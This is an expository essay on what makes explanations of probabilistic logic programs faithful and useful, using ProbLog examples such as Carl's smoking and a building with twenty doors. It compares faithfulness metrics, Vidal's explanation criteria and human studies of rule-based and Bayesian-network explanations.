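Every explanation of Carl's smoking so far has been correct, but some are misleading. The most probable world includes Ann's stress, which doesn't affect whether Carl smokes in that world. The best proof wrongly suggests that Carl could not smoke if Bob were calm. An explanation must therefore do more than avoid false statements, and researchers disagree about what else it must get right.

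### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a judge who consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

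People may make better decisions with unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make fewer mistakes, although the highlights would not show them how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness.

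Researchers had no agreed definition of a model's "reasoning", and Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests relied on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

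None of these assumptions is safe for a probabilistic logic program. The first fails because the original smokers program and the variant in which Bob never smokes always give the same result for Carl, but for different reasons. The second fails in the game of lights, where lowering the probability of red from 0.34 to 0.33 barely changes the chance of winning (0.514 to 0.508) but switches the best proof from red and green to blue and yellow. The best proof would count as unfaithful under a test based on this assumption, although both proofs are valid before and after the change. The third fails because Ann's stress matters only if she influences Bob.

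A program has an exact meaning, so one can compare an explanation with it directly. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a neural network, because an explanation that approximates the model loses information. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness. Strict faithfulness is often possible for a probabilistic logic program. For example, Vidal's explanations for Carl together reproduce the answer exactly. But such a complete explanation may be too long to read, so degrees of faithfulness matter here too.

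### Tests that rank the same explanations differently

Recent work mostly measures faithfulness by changing the input and watching the output. Two common measures come from DeYoung and colleagues. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey on language models, describes both as widely adopted, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses versions that count how often the prediction changes. Let $s$ be the model's score for its original answer, $x$ the input, and $R$ the parts of the input that the explanation picks out:

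$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(\text{only }R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because $R$ alone supports the answer, and high comprehensiveness, because the answer collapses without $R$.

Suppose all four lights in the game are on, and score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The two measures then give opposite verdicts on two candidate explanations:

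| Lights picked out | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| red and green | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| red and blue | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

Red and green together are enough to win, but switching them off changes nothing, because blue and yellow together are also enough. Switching off red and blue breaks both winning pairs, even though red and blue together don't win. The first pair is useful to the player and the second to an opponent, so I see no reason to call either explanation unfaithful.

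Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity applies to numerical scores and is their average squared error in predicting how the output will change. Shanklin and colleagues then write eight measures in a common form. The measures differ in how they interpret the explanation as a claim, which changed inputs they use to test that claim, and how they combine the results. A list of highlighted words expresses no definite claim until someone decides how to read it, so the paper recommends choosing the measure that fits the explanation's use.

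In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg make the related argument that an explanation should match the causal chain people attribute to it. Readers of "Carl smokes because Bob is stressed" will probably assume that Carl would not smoke if Bob were not stressed, which is false in the world where all four facts hold.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test such assumptions directly. They designed their measure for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. An observer, itself a language model, predicts how the first model will respond to a slightly different case, such as a patient with one or two details changed. The observer does this with and without the explanation, and the *normalized simulatability gain* is the share of the possible improvement that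 the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

A gain of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no help, and a negative value means that the explanation misleads.

We can try this on Carl's best proof by changing one fact at a time. Assume that an observer without an explanation always guesses that Carl will go on smoking, and that an observer with the proof expects him to stop only if a fact in the proof becomes false. In the most probable world where Carl smokes, the first observer is right about two of the four changes and the second is right about all four, so the gain is 1.

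In the world where all four facts hold, the uninformed observer is right three times, because only removing Bob's influence stops Carl. The informed observer is also right three times. They correctly predict the effect of removing Bob's influence but wrongly expect Carl to stop if Bob is calm. The gain is now 0, though the proof is as valid as before. Adding the proof through Ann would raise the gain to 1. Mayne and colleagues stress that the validity of any such test depends on which changed cases are chosen.

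### Vidal's criteria and five requirements

Vidal's 2022 paper gives three criteria for a good explanation of a query:

- *Causal structure*: it includes the chain of inferences from the query back to the probabilistic facts.
- *Minimality*: it contains nothing irrelevant, such as facts whose truth makes no difference to the query.
- *Understandability*: non-experts can follow it easily, and ideally the user can choose which information counts as relevant.

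Understandability depends on the reader, so only a test with people can establish it. The other two criteria concern the explanation's content, but neither mentions the query's probability or its other proofs. Vidal's theorem about preserving the probability applies to the method and is not one of the criteria for an explanation. In the 2024 paper, Vidal calls computing the probability "an orthogonal issue".

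More precise requirements make the rival views easier to compare. Let $W_q$ be the set of worlds where the query is true, and $W_E$ the set of worlds that fit at least one of the sets of choices in the explanation $E$.

1. *Soundness*: the query is true in every world the explanation allows, $W_E\subseteq W_q$.
2. *Coverage*: the explanation allows every world where the query is true, $W_q\subseteq W_E$.
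3. *Relevance*: deleting any choice from one of the explanation's sets would make it unsound.
4. *Probability*: the explanation gives the correct value of $P(q)$.
5. *Prediction*: after any change to the truth or probability of a fact, it gives the correct new value of $P(q)$.

Some of these properties imply others. If an explanation is sound and covers every world in $W_q$, then $W_E=W_q$, so it gives the correct probability and predictions. Conversely, an explanation that predicts the correct probability after every possible change to the facts' probabilities must also have $W_E=W_q$, because setting every fact's probability to 0 or 1 picks out a single world.

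Getting one probability right is much easier. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, *fidelity* measures how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. The one-line program `0.2448::smokes(carl)` has perfect fidelity in this sense for the query about Carl, but it doesn't explain where the probability comes from.

An explanation can meet all five requirements and still leave out the rules. The original smokers program and the variant have the same $W_q$, so the five requirements cannot distinguish between them. A faithful explanation must therefore also preserve the chain of inference, which is Vidal's first criterion.

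*Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic* (2013) defines coverage more strictly, calling a set of explanations covering only if every explanation of the query contains a member of the set. ProbLog's mutually exclusive proofs of Carl's smoking don't meet this definition. The plain proof through Ann contains neither of them because it doesn't specify whether Bob is stressed, while the exclusive version requires that he isn't.

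### From the program to the number

So far, "faithful" has meant faithful to the program's meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, say an explanation should reflect how the model reached its answer. ProbLog reaches its answer through a computation that looks nothing like a proof. Fierens and colleagues describe the steps, which for Carl are as follows.

**Grounding.** The system works backwards from the query, replaces variables with names and keeps only the rules that matter:

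```
smokes(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), smokes(bob).
smokes(bob) :- stress(bob).
smokes(bob) :- influences(ann,bob), smokes(ann).
smokes(ann) :- stress(ann).
```

**Conversion to a Boolean formula.** Each conclusion becomes true if and only if one of its rules applies:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{smokes(carl)}&\leftrightarrow \text{influences(bob,carl)}\wedge\text{smokes(bob)}\\
\text{smokes(bob)}&\leftrightarrow \text{stress(bob)}\vee(\text{influences(ann,bob)}\wedge\text{smokes(ann)})\\
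\text{smokes(ann)}&\leftrightarrow \text{stress(ann)}
\end{aligned}$$

The system adds the condition that Carl smokes. It then gives each probabilistic fact the weight $p$ if true and $1-p$ if false, and gives derived statements such as "Bob smokes" the weight 1. A world's probability is the product of these weights.

The system compiles the formula into a circuit by rewriting it so that every "and" joins parts that share no statements and every "or" joins alternatives that exclude each other.

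**Weighted model counting.** Multiplication replaces "and", addition replaces "or", and the system evaluates the circuit from the bottom up. The result is the total weight of the worlds that satisfy the formula. Leaving out factors equal to 1, the calculation could be

$$0.3\times\big(0.8+0.2\times0.1\times0.8\big)=0.2448.$$

Fierens and colleagues prove that the formula has the same worlds as the program, with the same probabilities, so the number is correct. But Carl's two proofs have probabilities 0.24 and 0.024, and neither number occurs in the calculation. The product 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 belongs to the case where Bob is calm. Another circuit could consider Ann's influence first:

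$$0.3\times\big(0.1\times(0.8+0.2\times0.8)+0.9\times0.8\big)=0.2448.$$

The program and the answer are the same, but the steps are different.

Like a search for proofs, grounding follows the rules back from the query, but it stores its results to avoid proving the same statement twice and doesn't need to list the proofs one by one. In Cabalar and Muñiz's example of captains and riflemen, a row of 20 hills has more than a million proofs but only about 80 rules after grounding, so a tool could print a million proof trees that the computation never built.

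When a program contains loops, the computation resembles it even less. In an example from Fierens and colleagues, two people may each smoke because of stress or because the other smokes and influences them. To break the loop, the conversion produces a formula in which the first person smokes if the second *smokes* and influences them, but the second smokes if the first is *stressed* and influences them. The formula is correct, but its conditions for the two people differ, while the program's are the same. A faithful account of the computation would have to include this difference, even though it is irrelevant to smoking.

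Even the mutually exclusive proofs come from a separate calculation, since ProbLog's documentation lists the "explain" mode apart from standard inference.

### Does it matter how the machine got there?

An explanation arguably doesn't have to follow the steps the machine took. The user asked how likely Carl is to smoke under these facts and rules, and the answer depends only on the program, not on the order of the machine's calculations. Similarly, someone who wants to know why a restaurant bill comes to £60 needs the prices of the dishes, not a description of the till's circuits. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, made a similar case for expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice. They considered a trace of the system's steps far more suitable for the engineers who maintain it than for its users. They argued that an effective explanation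 often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information.

The opposing argument is that the system may not have computed what the program means. In the example of two people who influence each other, each person is stressed with probability 0.2 and each influence holds with probability 0.3. The first person therefore smokes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.248. A faulty system that fails to break the loop would also count a world in which neither person is stressed and both smoke only because of each other. That would add 0.8² × 0.3² = 0.0576, so the system would report 0.3056. A separate tool would still print the correct proofs, which would make the wrong number look well supported.

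Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Here the claim would fail the test, because the answer is wrong even though the program is perfectly readable.

I think the first argument is stronger when inference is exact and the software works. Most users then lose nothing by not seeing the circuit. The second argument is a reason to check the probability rather than to show users the circuit. The first person's two proofs have probabilities 0.2 and 0.06 and share no facts, so the answer should be 1 − 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.248, and anyone who works this out will notice the fault. However, this check requires all the proofs, and a separate program would have to do it for large queries.

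When inference is approximate, the computation belongs in the explanation. If a system stops after Carl's best proof and reports 0.24 instead of 0.2448, the user has to be told that it stopped early, because the facts and rules alone cannot explain the difference.

### Twenty unlocked doors

A proof can be faithful to the program and still badly mislead. Suppose a building has twenty outside doors, each unlocked with probability 0.1 independently of the others, and one unlocked door is enough to get in:

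```
0.1::unlocked(D) :- door(D).
way_in :- unlocked(D).
```

With the twenty doors listed as facts, there are twenty proofs of `way_in`, each with probability 0.1. The probability that there is a way in is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.878.$$

All the proofs are equally good, so a tool that shows only the best one might pick door 1 and print "There is a way in because door 1 is unlocked (probability 0.1)". This explanation is sound, contains nothing irrelevant, gives the whole chain of inference and is very easy to read, so it seems to meet all three of Vidal's criteria. But a reader who takes 0.1 as the probability that there is a way in will conclude that the building is probably secure.

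A reader who locks door 1 because of the explanation lowers the probability of a way in only from 0.878 to 0.865. If a burglar has already got in through one of the doors, the probability that door 1 was unlocked is only 0.114.

The other lists of choices don't help much:

- The most probable world with a way in has exactly one unlocked door. Given that there is a way in, two or more doors are unlocked with probability 0.69.
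- Showing more proofs helps slowly. It takes seven to account for a probability above one half.
- The twenty proofs' probabilities add up to 2.
- Mutually exclusive proofs add up correctly, but the second requires door 1 to be locked, the third requires doors 1 and 2 to be locked, and so on. The full list contains 190 such conditions, and none of them helps anyone get in.

A person would say, "There are twenty doors, each is unlocked with probability 0.1, and one is enough." This covers every case because it describes the doors as a group, as the rule does. One could also explain when there is no way in, which happens only if all twenty doors are locked and has probability 0.122. That single sufficient set for the negated query explains the query's high probability better than any proof of the query.

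### Stating what is missing

An explanation that leaves something out should state how much. For the building, the tool could print, "Door 1 is one of twenty possible ways in. It is unlocked with probability 0.1, and the probability that at least one door is unlocked is 0.878." This adds only one sentence and keeps readers from mistaking 0.1 for the probability that someone can get in.

If the exact probability is too hard to compute, bounds like those in *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* can be used instead. For the building, one explanation of the query and one of its negation would place the query's probability between 0.1 and 0.878. The user would see from this wide gap that one door may account for only a small part of the probability.

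An explanation can leave out something important even when the missing probability is small. For example, the route through Ann matters to someone who plans to help Bob relax. The tool should therefore give both the missing probability and the most probable route it left out.

Shanklin and colleagues discuss a legal setting in which some omissions are acceptable. A US lender that refuses credit must state the "principal reasons", but the official interpretation of the rules doesn't require the lender to describe how or why each factor counted against the applicant. A list of factors is enough, although it would fail Vidal's first criterion. The interpretation gives two sample methods for choosing the factors, which compare the applicant either with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score or with the average for all applicants. These methods could select different factors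 for the same person, so a notice would be clearer if it named the comparison group.

### The five views applied to Carl

The table compares the five kinds of explanation before anyone has seen Carl smoke. Each list of facts or chain of inference is assumed to be complete, as a reader might assume. Sufficient sets and chains each have one row for the best proof alone and one for both proofs. The chains show who smokes at each step. The correct probability is 0.2448, or 0.024 if Bob is calm.

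| Explanation | Sound? | Worlds covered, out of 5 | Irrelevant facts | Probability given | Probability if Bob is calm | Shows that Carl's smoking depends on Bob's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable world | Yes | 1 | Both facts about Ann | 0.1728 | 0 | No |
| Best sufficient set | Yes | 4 | None | 0.24 | 0 | No |
| Covering set | Yes | 5 | None | 0.2448 | 0.024 | No |
| Best chain of inference | Yes | 4 | None | 0.24 | 0 | Yes |
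| Both chains | Yes | 5 | None | 0.2448 | 0.024 | Yes |
| Causal account: the effect of removing Bob's stress | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | Not given | 0.024 | Only if the user asks about it |
| Contribution: expected Shapley values | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | 0.2448, as a sum | 0.1296, by subtracting the share of Bob's stress | No |

Showing both chains works best on this program, but there are only two proofs to show. For the building with twenty doors, the same method would produce twenty nearly identical explanations.

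The causal account gets its one prediction right because it uses the whole program, but it doesn't show how Carl would come to smoke.

The expected Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they poorly predict the effect of removing Bob's stress, which has a share of 0.1152 but lowers the probability by 0.2208 when removed. Judged by infidelity on this one change, the values are unfaithful. Sensitivity would pass, since 0.8 × 0.276 = 0.2208. But the Shapley values are meant only to divide up the present probability, and they do that correctly.

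### Requirements that conflict

Soundness does not conflict with any of the other requirements, so a tool that lists sets of choices or proofs should always be sound.

Coverage often conflicts with brevity. Vidal's minimality doesn't resolve this conflict, because it removes irrelevant facts from each proof but doesn't limit the number of proofs. When the proofs follow a common pattern, describing them together, as with the doors, avoids the conflict. But if twenty unrelated faults could each stop a machine, the explanation will have to be long or incomplete.

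Relevance conflicts with the wish for probabilities that add up. Proofs without unnecessary conditions can overlap, and making them exclusive brings such conditions in. One alternative is to keep the plain proofs and subtract the overlap separately. For Carl this works well:

$$0.24+0.024-0.0192=0.2448.$$

For the twenty doors, the same correction needs a term for every combination of doors, over a million in all, so it is better to give the total without asking the reader to add anything.

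An explanation that is faithful to the computation must describe the circuit, so it can't also provide the chain of inference that Vidal demands, which the circuit no longer contains. A developer who suspects a fault in the compiler needs to see the circuit, but most other users need the chain.

How much coverage an explanation needs depends on the question. To show how Carl could come to smoke, one sound proof with its rules is enough, and it can leave out Ann. To explain why the probability is 0.2448, an explanation must cover every world where he smokes, though it could leave out the intermediate conclusions. Someone who wants to change the outcome needs both that coverage and the rules, and has to know that the rules are causal. If Carl already smokes and the question is whether Bob's stress or Ann's influence caused it, even an explanation that meets all five requirements may not settle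 it, because none of them covers the order of events.

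## Whether people understand the explanations

An explanation can be sound, minimal and complete and still be useless to the person who asked for it, and only experiments with people can show whether it helps. No such experiment on explanations of probabilistic logic programs has been found, though one may exist, so Vidal's view that non-experts find rules easier to read than proof trees remains an assumption. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on logic programs without probabilities and on Bayesian networks, which have probabilities but no rules.

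### Can people use the rules?

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measured understanding by having participants study a logic program and then answer questions about particular cases. They defined the program's comprehensibility as the participants' average score.

In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course worked through programs that defined a grandfather, a grandparent, a great-grandparent and an ancestor. Each program called its relation "p", so the students had to work out the meaning from the rules. The students had the most trouble with the ancestor program, even though it was short, and only 32 could say what it defined. Those 32 answered an average of 5.75 of the seven questions about it correctly, compared with 3.08 for the 39 who named it wrongly.

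This is probably because the ancestor rule refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. The second smokers rule has the same form. Vidal's explanations avoid the difficulty because they have separate steps for Bob and Carl. This counts in their favour, but Muggleton and colleagues did not test steps written this way.

Some of the programs included an extra predicate for "parent", which resembles a visible intermediate conclusion in Vidal's method. The predicate did not help in general. The best sign of a benefit came from the great-grandparent program, which the predicate shortens from eight rules to three, and only under the hardest test conditions. The p-value, the chance of so large a difference if the predicate had no effect, was 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. There is therefore little evidence that an intermediate conclusion such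 as "Bob smokes" makes an explanation easier to follow.

The second experiment disguised the grandparent rules as a problem in an invented chemistry. Of 22 students who saw only examples, one worked out the rules. The other 21 scored 1.76 out of 7 on average, and 5.24 after seeing rules that a machine-learning system had found. Another 21 students saw the rules from the start and scored 4.33, so practice cannot account for most of the gain. These students knew Prolog, the rules were certain, and the experiment compared having rules with having none. The result is a good reason to show people rules, but it leaves open which rules to show and how to combine them with probabilities.

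### When an explanation does harm

Rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, disguised as a contest for islands and resources so that experience would be less help. During training, half the participants saw text and pictures based on machine-learned rules, and the other half saw only which move was right. The analysis covered 58 of 90 online participants, all with middling scores at the start, in two groups of 29. The effect depended on how many moves the player needed to win:

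- For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference.
- For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, that group's performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to the number of possible strategies that a learner has to search. If a strategy has $n$ rules, each built from one of $m$ patterns with at most $j$ conditions, and there are $p$ predicates to choose from, the number of candidates is about

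$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In this game $m=4$, $p=2$ and $j=2$. Two rules allow 1,024 candidates, four allow about a million, and the seven rules for winning in three moves allow 34 billion. Ai and colleagues set the limit at two rules for the online group and four for a small group of students, based on the strategies that participants could put into words. They also argue that an explanation does not help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, which would account for the one-move result.

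Ai and colleagues estimated these limits from the same experiment they used to test them. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and the evidence of harm comes from a single group of 29. The limit also concerns learning a strategy for later use, so people may still be able to read an explanation with more than two rules. Even so, a tool's designer cannot assume that a correct explanation will do no harm. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complex ideas in smaller steps, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) follows this up by comparing the orders in which people learn concepts.

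### What people offer as a reason

*Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) tested the most probable explanation (MPE) against the explanations people give. In one of its stories, an alien has a fever. Disease A causes the fever on its own, and disease B causes it together with C or D. Participants saw how common each disease was and wrote down the single best explanation.

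For problems of this form, 40% answered A and 43% answered B and C. Both answers are minimal sufficient sets. Hardly anyone gave a complete world, and the MPE's ranking of explanations had a correlation of −0.06 with how often people gave them, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The most probable sufficient set doesn't describe people's choices well either, because B and C together were less probable than A. A tool that printed only the most probable proof would therefore have left out B and C, the most popular answer.

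That experiment analysed responses from 109 people. In a second one, 165 others rated ready-made explanations, and the MPE again matched human judgement less well than two other methods. One of these scores an explanation by how much better it predicts the observation than the alternatives do, and the other is based on what an intervention would change. On the fever problem the gap was small, with scores of 5.26 for the MPE and 5.43 and 5.60 for the other two, out of a possible 7. None of the methods predicted well what people wrote in the first experiment, where the best correlation for this problem was 0.22. Both experiments measured which explanations people prefer, and people may prefer an explanation that gives them a wrong idea of how the fever arises.

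In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, written around 1990, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) studied how people reason instead of what they prefer. They asked people to think aloud about problems. In one, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, and either he is catching a cold or a cat has set off his allergy. He then notices small paw prints, and later hears a small dog barking next door. The problem is to judge how likely the cold is at each stage.

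Most people answered easily, and almost always in words instead of numbers. They said the cold was about as likely as not, then less likely because the paw prints suggested a cat, then more likely again because a dog could have left them. Some reasoned step by step about whether each clue made the next belief more or less likely. More often, people made up one or two complete stories, such as "Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog left the prints", and compared them. Henrion and Druzdzel turned each strategy into a method of explanation.

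### Directions and stories

*Qualitative propagation* follows the first strategy. It marks each step with a plus or a minus, according to whether it raises or lowers the next belief:

1. The barking makes a dog more likely (+).
2. The dog could have left the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely (−).
3. Without a cat, an allergic reaction is less likely (+, because the two beliefs fall together).
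4. With the allergy less likely, a cold is needed to account for the sneezing (−, because one belief falls and the other rises).

Multiplying the signs gives a plus, so the barking makes the cold more likely. Steps 2 and 4 are cases of explaining away, so the method would also work for Bob's stress and Ann's influence once we know that Carl smokes.

This is close to how a person would put it, but it doesn't show how large each change is. Seeing Carl smoke raises the probability that Bob influences him from 0.3 to 1, and the probability that Ann influences Bob only from 0.1 to 0.118, yet both changes are marked with a plus. The method as described also requires two-valued variables with at most one path between any two of them, which rules out the loop between John and Rose in the asthma program.

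*Scenario-based explanation* follows the second strategy. Henrion and Druzdzel's program, QIQ, lists the most probable stories in which a statement is true and the most probable ones in which it is false. When the only evidence is that Harry has sneezed, the most probable story with a cold, which has no cat in it, has a probability of 0.47. The most probable story without a cold, in which a cat causes an allergy, has a probability of 0.48. QIQ explains that the two are close because a cold is much less likely than no cold, but a cat is also much less likely than no cat. It groups the less likely stories, which have a total probability of 0.06, into a single line.

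For Carl, one could use the same layout with sufficient sets in place of full stories:

| Carl smokes | Probability | Carl doesn't smoke | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is stressed and influences Carl | 0.24 | Bob doesn't influence Carl | 0.7 |
| Other cases | 0.0048 | Other cases | 0.0552 |

This small table shows how Carl could come to smoke and why he probably doesn't, and its numbers add up to 1. On whether readers benefit, Henrion and Druzdzel report only that an initial evaluation was encouraging and that larger comparisons are needed for firmer conclusions.

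### Trials with Bayesian networks

In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide case with four kinds of explanation: a tree of arguments, a set of scenarios, a table with three levels of detail, and an English description of the most probable explanation. The scenarios left the fewest people in doubt, and 12 people reached a conclusion confidently from them. Thirteen could not reach a conclusion from the table. Eleven people found the plain network diagram more informative than any of the explanations. Four found the English text the easiest to understand, but six complained that its language was unnatural.

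The scenarios had an advantage because the network came from a paper that introduced the scenario method. The survey also recorded only whether people thought they understood, so someone who confidently reached a wrong conclusion would count as a success.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for describing in words how evidence affects the conclusion along each important path. In a study, 25 people from computing and engineering rated these texts as more useful than those of an earlier method. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reports a test of the texts on 124 members of the public, using a network about car insurance. Ratings of understanding and trust rose significantly when the explanation was added, but everyone had first seen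 the prediction without it, so a second look at the same problem may account for part of the rise. Many participants thought the prediction was justified even without the explanation, which makes trust a poor measure of what an explanation adds.

The most informative of these trials also had 124 participants. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) asked questions with right and wrong answers and paid participants 25p for each correct answer. Several of the researchers had worked on BARD, a system that groups of analysts use to build a Bayesian network together in rounds of discussion, and that drafts part of the written report (Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020, *BARD*). That work led to a three-year project on explaining such networks automatically.

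The 2025 experiment used small networks about invented subjects, such as a skin condition that might come from a beach or a brand of sunscreen. Participants saw text explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both, or neither, in groups of 30 to 32. Each network had two versions with different numbers and different right answers, so participants could not answer correctly from common sense alone. All three formats improved answers about how much an observation matters, which paths carry its effect, and how one observation changes the effect of another. Text and diagrams together worked better than text alone for questions about paths, and better than diagrams alone for questions about the size of an effect.

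The explanations stated or showed the answers to these questions, so the experiment mainly shows that people could find the answers and read them correctly. That is still useful to know, because many of Butz's participants could not understand a table. Only three questions asked people to combine an explanation with their own reasoning to predict the effect of a further observation, and none asked them to spot a mistake in the network. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, and 55 people never reached the main study because they dropped out, ran out of time or failed the introductory questions, so a tool for the general public would have a harder task.

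The weights of evidence discussed earlier depend on the order of the observations. Nyberg and Mascaro's team avoid this by measuring each observation's effect given all the others. Suppose Carl smokes and Bob is stressed, and the question is whether Ann influences Bob. Carl's smoking then contributes nothing and Bob's stress contributes −0.018. The sum is −0.018, although the two observations together leave the probability unchanged at 0.1. To prevent confusion, the explanations also describe what an observation would contribute without the others, since readers could otherwise conclude that Carl's smoking is irrelevant even on its own.

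### Words, percentages or counts

Participants in the think-aloud study preferred words to numbers, but people disagree about what the words mean. Henrion and Druzdzel note that nuclear safety engineers and physicians understand "uncommon" very differently, and that "unlikely" may not mean the same for an allergy as for a death in surgery. In their own examples, QIQ describes 0.52 as "slightly more likely than not" and 0.44 as "fairly unlikely", which makes a modest drop sound like a reversal. QIQ prints the number next to the phrase, which seems the safest course.

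Words for *changes* in probability are no easier. Sevilla and colleagues choose theirs by the change in the logarithm of the odds, or weight of evidence. A change above 1 is "strong", above 0.5 "moderate" and above 0.1 "weak". Seeing Carl smoke would be strong evidence for Bob's stress (2.53) and weak evidence for Ann's influence (0.18). Those labels sound right, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 would also count as strong, and one from 0.5 to 0.7 only as moderate. Henrion and Druzdzel cite an experiment in which people's use of such phrases followed differences in probability more closely than ratios of probabilities or odds. This suggests that most readers would expect the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to get the stronger label.

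Counts of cases, or *natural frequencies*, are an alternative to decimals and percentages. Imagine 1,000 groups like Ann, Bob and Carl:

- In 300 of them, Bob influences Carl.
- In 240 of those 300, Bob is stressed, so Carl smokes.
- In about 5 of the remaining 60, Ann gets Bob to smoke, and Carl smokes too.

Carl therefore smokes in about 245 groups. The counts can be added because each group appears only once, and the reader can see that the third line covers only the cases left over from the second. ProbLog's mutually exclusive proofs contain the same information, but they make "Bob is not stressed" look like a requirement of the route through Ann. Pacer and colleagues gave participants counts out of 1,000 but did not compare them with percentages, so their experiments don't show whether counts help.

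### Arguing with a ProbLog program

Another form of explanation presents the program as a debate. *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (Toni, Potyka and colleagues, 2023) defines an argument as a tree of rules that leads from assumptions, which are probabilistic facts and statements with "not", to a claim. One argument attacks another if it proves something that the other assumes to be false. Each possible world includes only the arguments whose probabilistic facts hold there, and an argument is accepted if nothing attacks it or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers.

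Toni and colleagues prove that a query's success probability equals the total probability of the worlds with a winning argument for it. Adding up the probabilities of the separate arguments gives only an upper bound. For Carl, the success probability is again 0.2448 and the upper bound 0.264, because the arguments that he smokes are his two proofs.

The debate is more useful for explaining why something is false than why it is true. The claim that Carl doesn't smoke rests only on the assumption that he doesn't. Two arguments attack it, one from Bob's stress and one through Ann, and the claim holds in the worlds where neither argument can be made. A reader can see at once which proofs have to fail, without reconstructing them from a list of choices.

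In the covid program, the argument that p1 caught the disease from p2 assumes that p1 was not protected. A user might object that p1 was vaccinated. The tool could reply that vaccination protects only people who are not vulnerable, and that p1 is vulnerable. By objecting, the user would learn of a rule that Vidal's tree for the same proof omits.

In Toni and colleagues' framework, no argument can attack a probabilistic fact, so users cannot dispute these facts within the debate. If a user objects that Bob is not stressed, the tool has to enter this as evidence or change the program, and then compute a new probability.

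Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023), in *SMProbLog*, translate in the opposite direction, from debates to probabilistic logic programs. Their example is a text about sorting rubbish in Berlin, in which arguments support and attack one another. A user can ask how strongly to believe one argument given the rest, or how that belief would change if they accepted another. Unlike standard ProbLog, their system allows two arguments to attack each other.

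The idea of a dialogue is older than either paper. Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues (1999), in *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, built a system that generates arguments in English from a Bayesian network and lets the user explore them while keeping track of the concepts under discussion. A dialogue suits people who know what to ask, but someone who has seen only Carl's best proof has no particular reason to ask about Ann. Toni and colleagues leave to future work whether argumentative explanations increase users' trust in ProbLog's answers.

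### How much to leave out

Every readable explanation of a large program leaves something out. QIQ lists only stories that contribute more than 10% of a statement's probability, and it keeps the total contribution of the unlisted stories below 15%. Henrion and Druzdzel say that two to four stories often account for most of the probability, and these limits work well in such cases.

Both limits fail for the building with twenty doors. Each story specifies exactly which doors are unlocked, and none contributes more than 1.6% of the probability that there is a way in. QIQ would list no stories under the first limit and would have to list about 1,400 to satisfy the second. One sentence about the doors as a group would help more than either list.

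The limits can also distort small examples. A 10% limit would remove Ann's route to Carl, even though that route matters to anyone who plans to help Bob relax. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest ranking stories by importance as well as probability, so that a doctor would still see an unlikely story that ends in death.

Sevilla and colleagues' method simplifies differently, by treating nearly independent paths as independent. On seven networks, the probabilities implied by its arguments differed from the computed ones by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, mostly because the method overstates the strength of the evidence. The ranking of the probabilities was almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.92. Readers would therefore usually learn which conclusions are more likely, but an error of 0.14 could easily put a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

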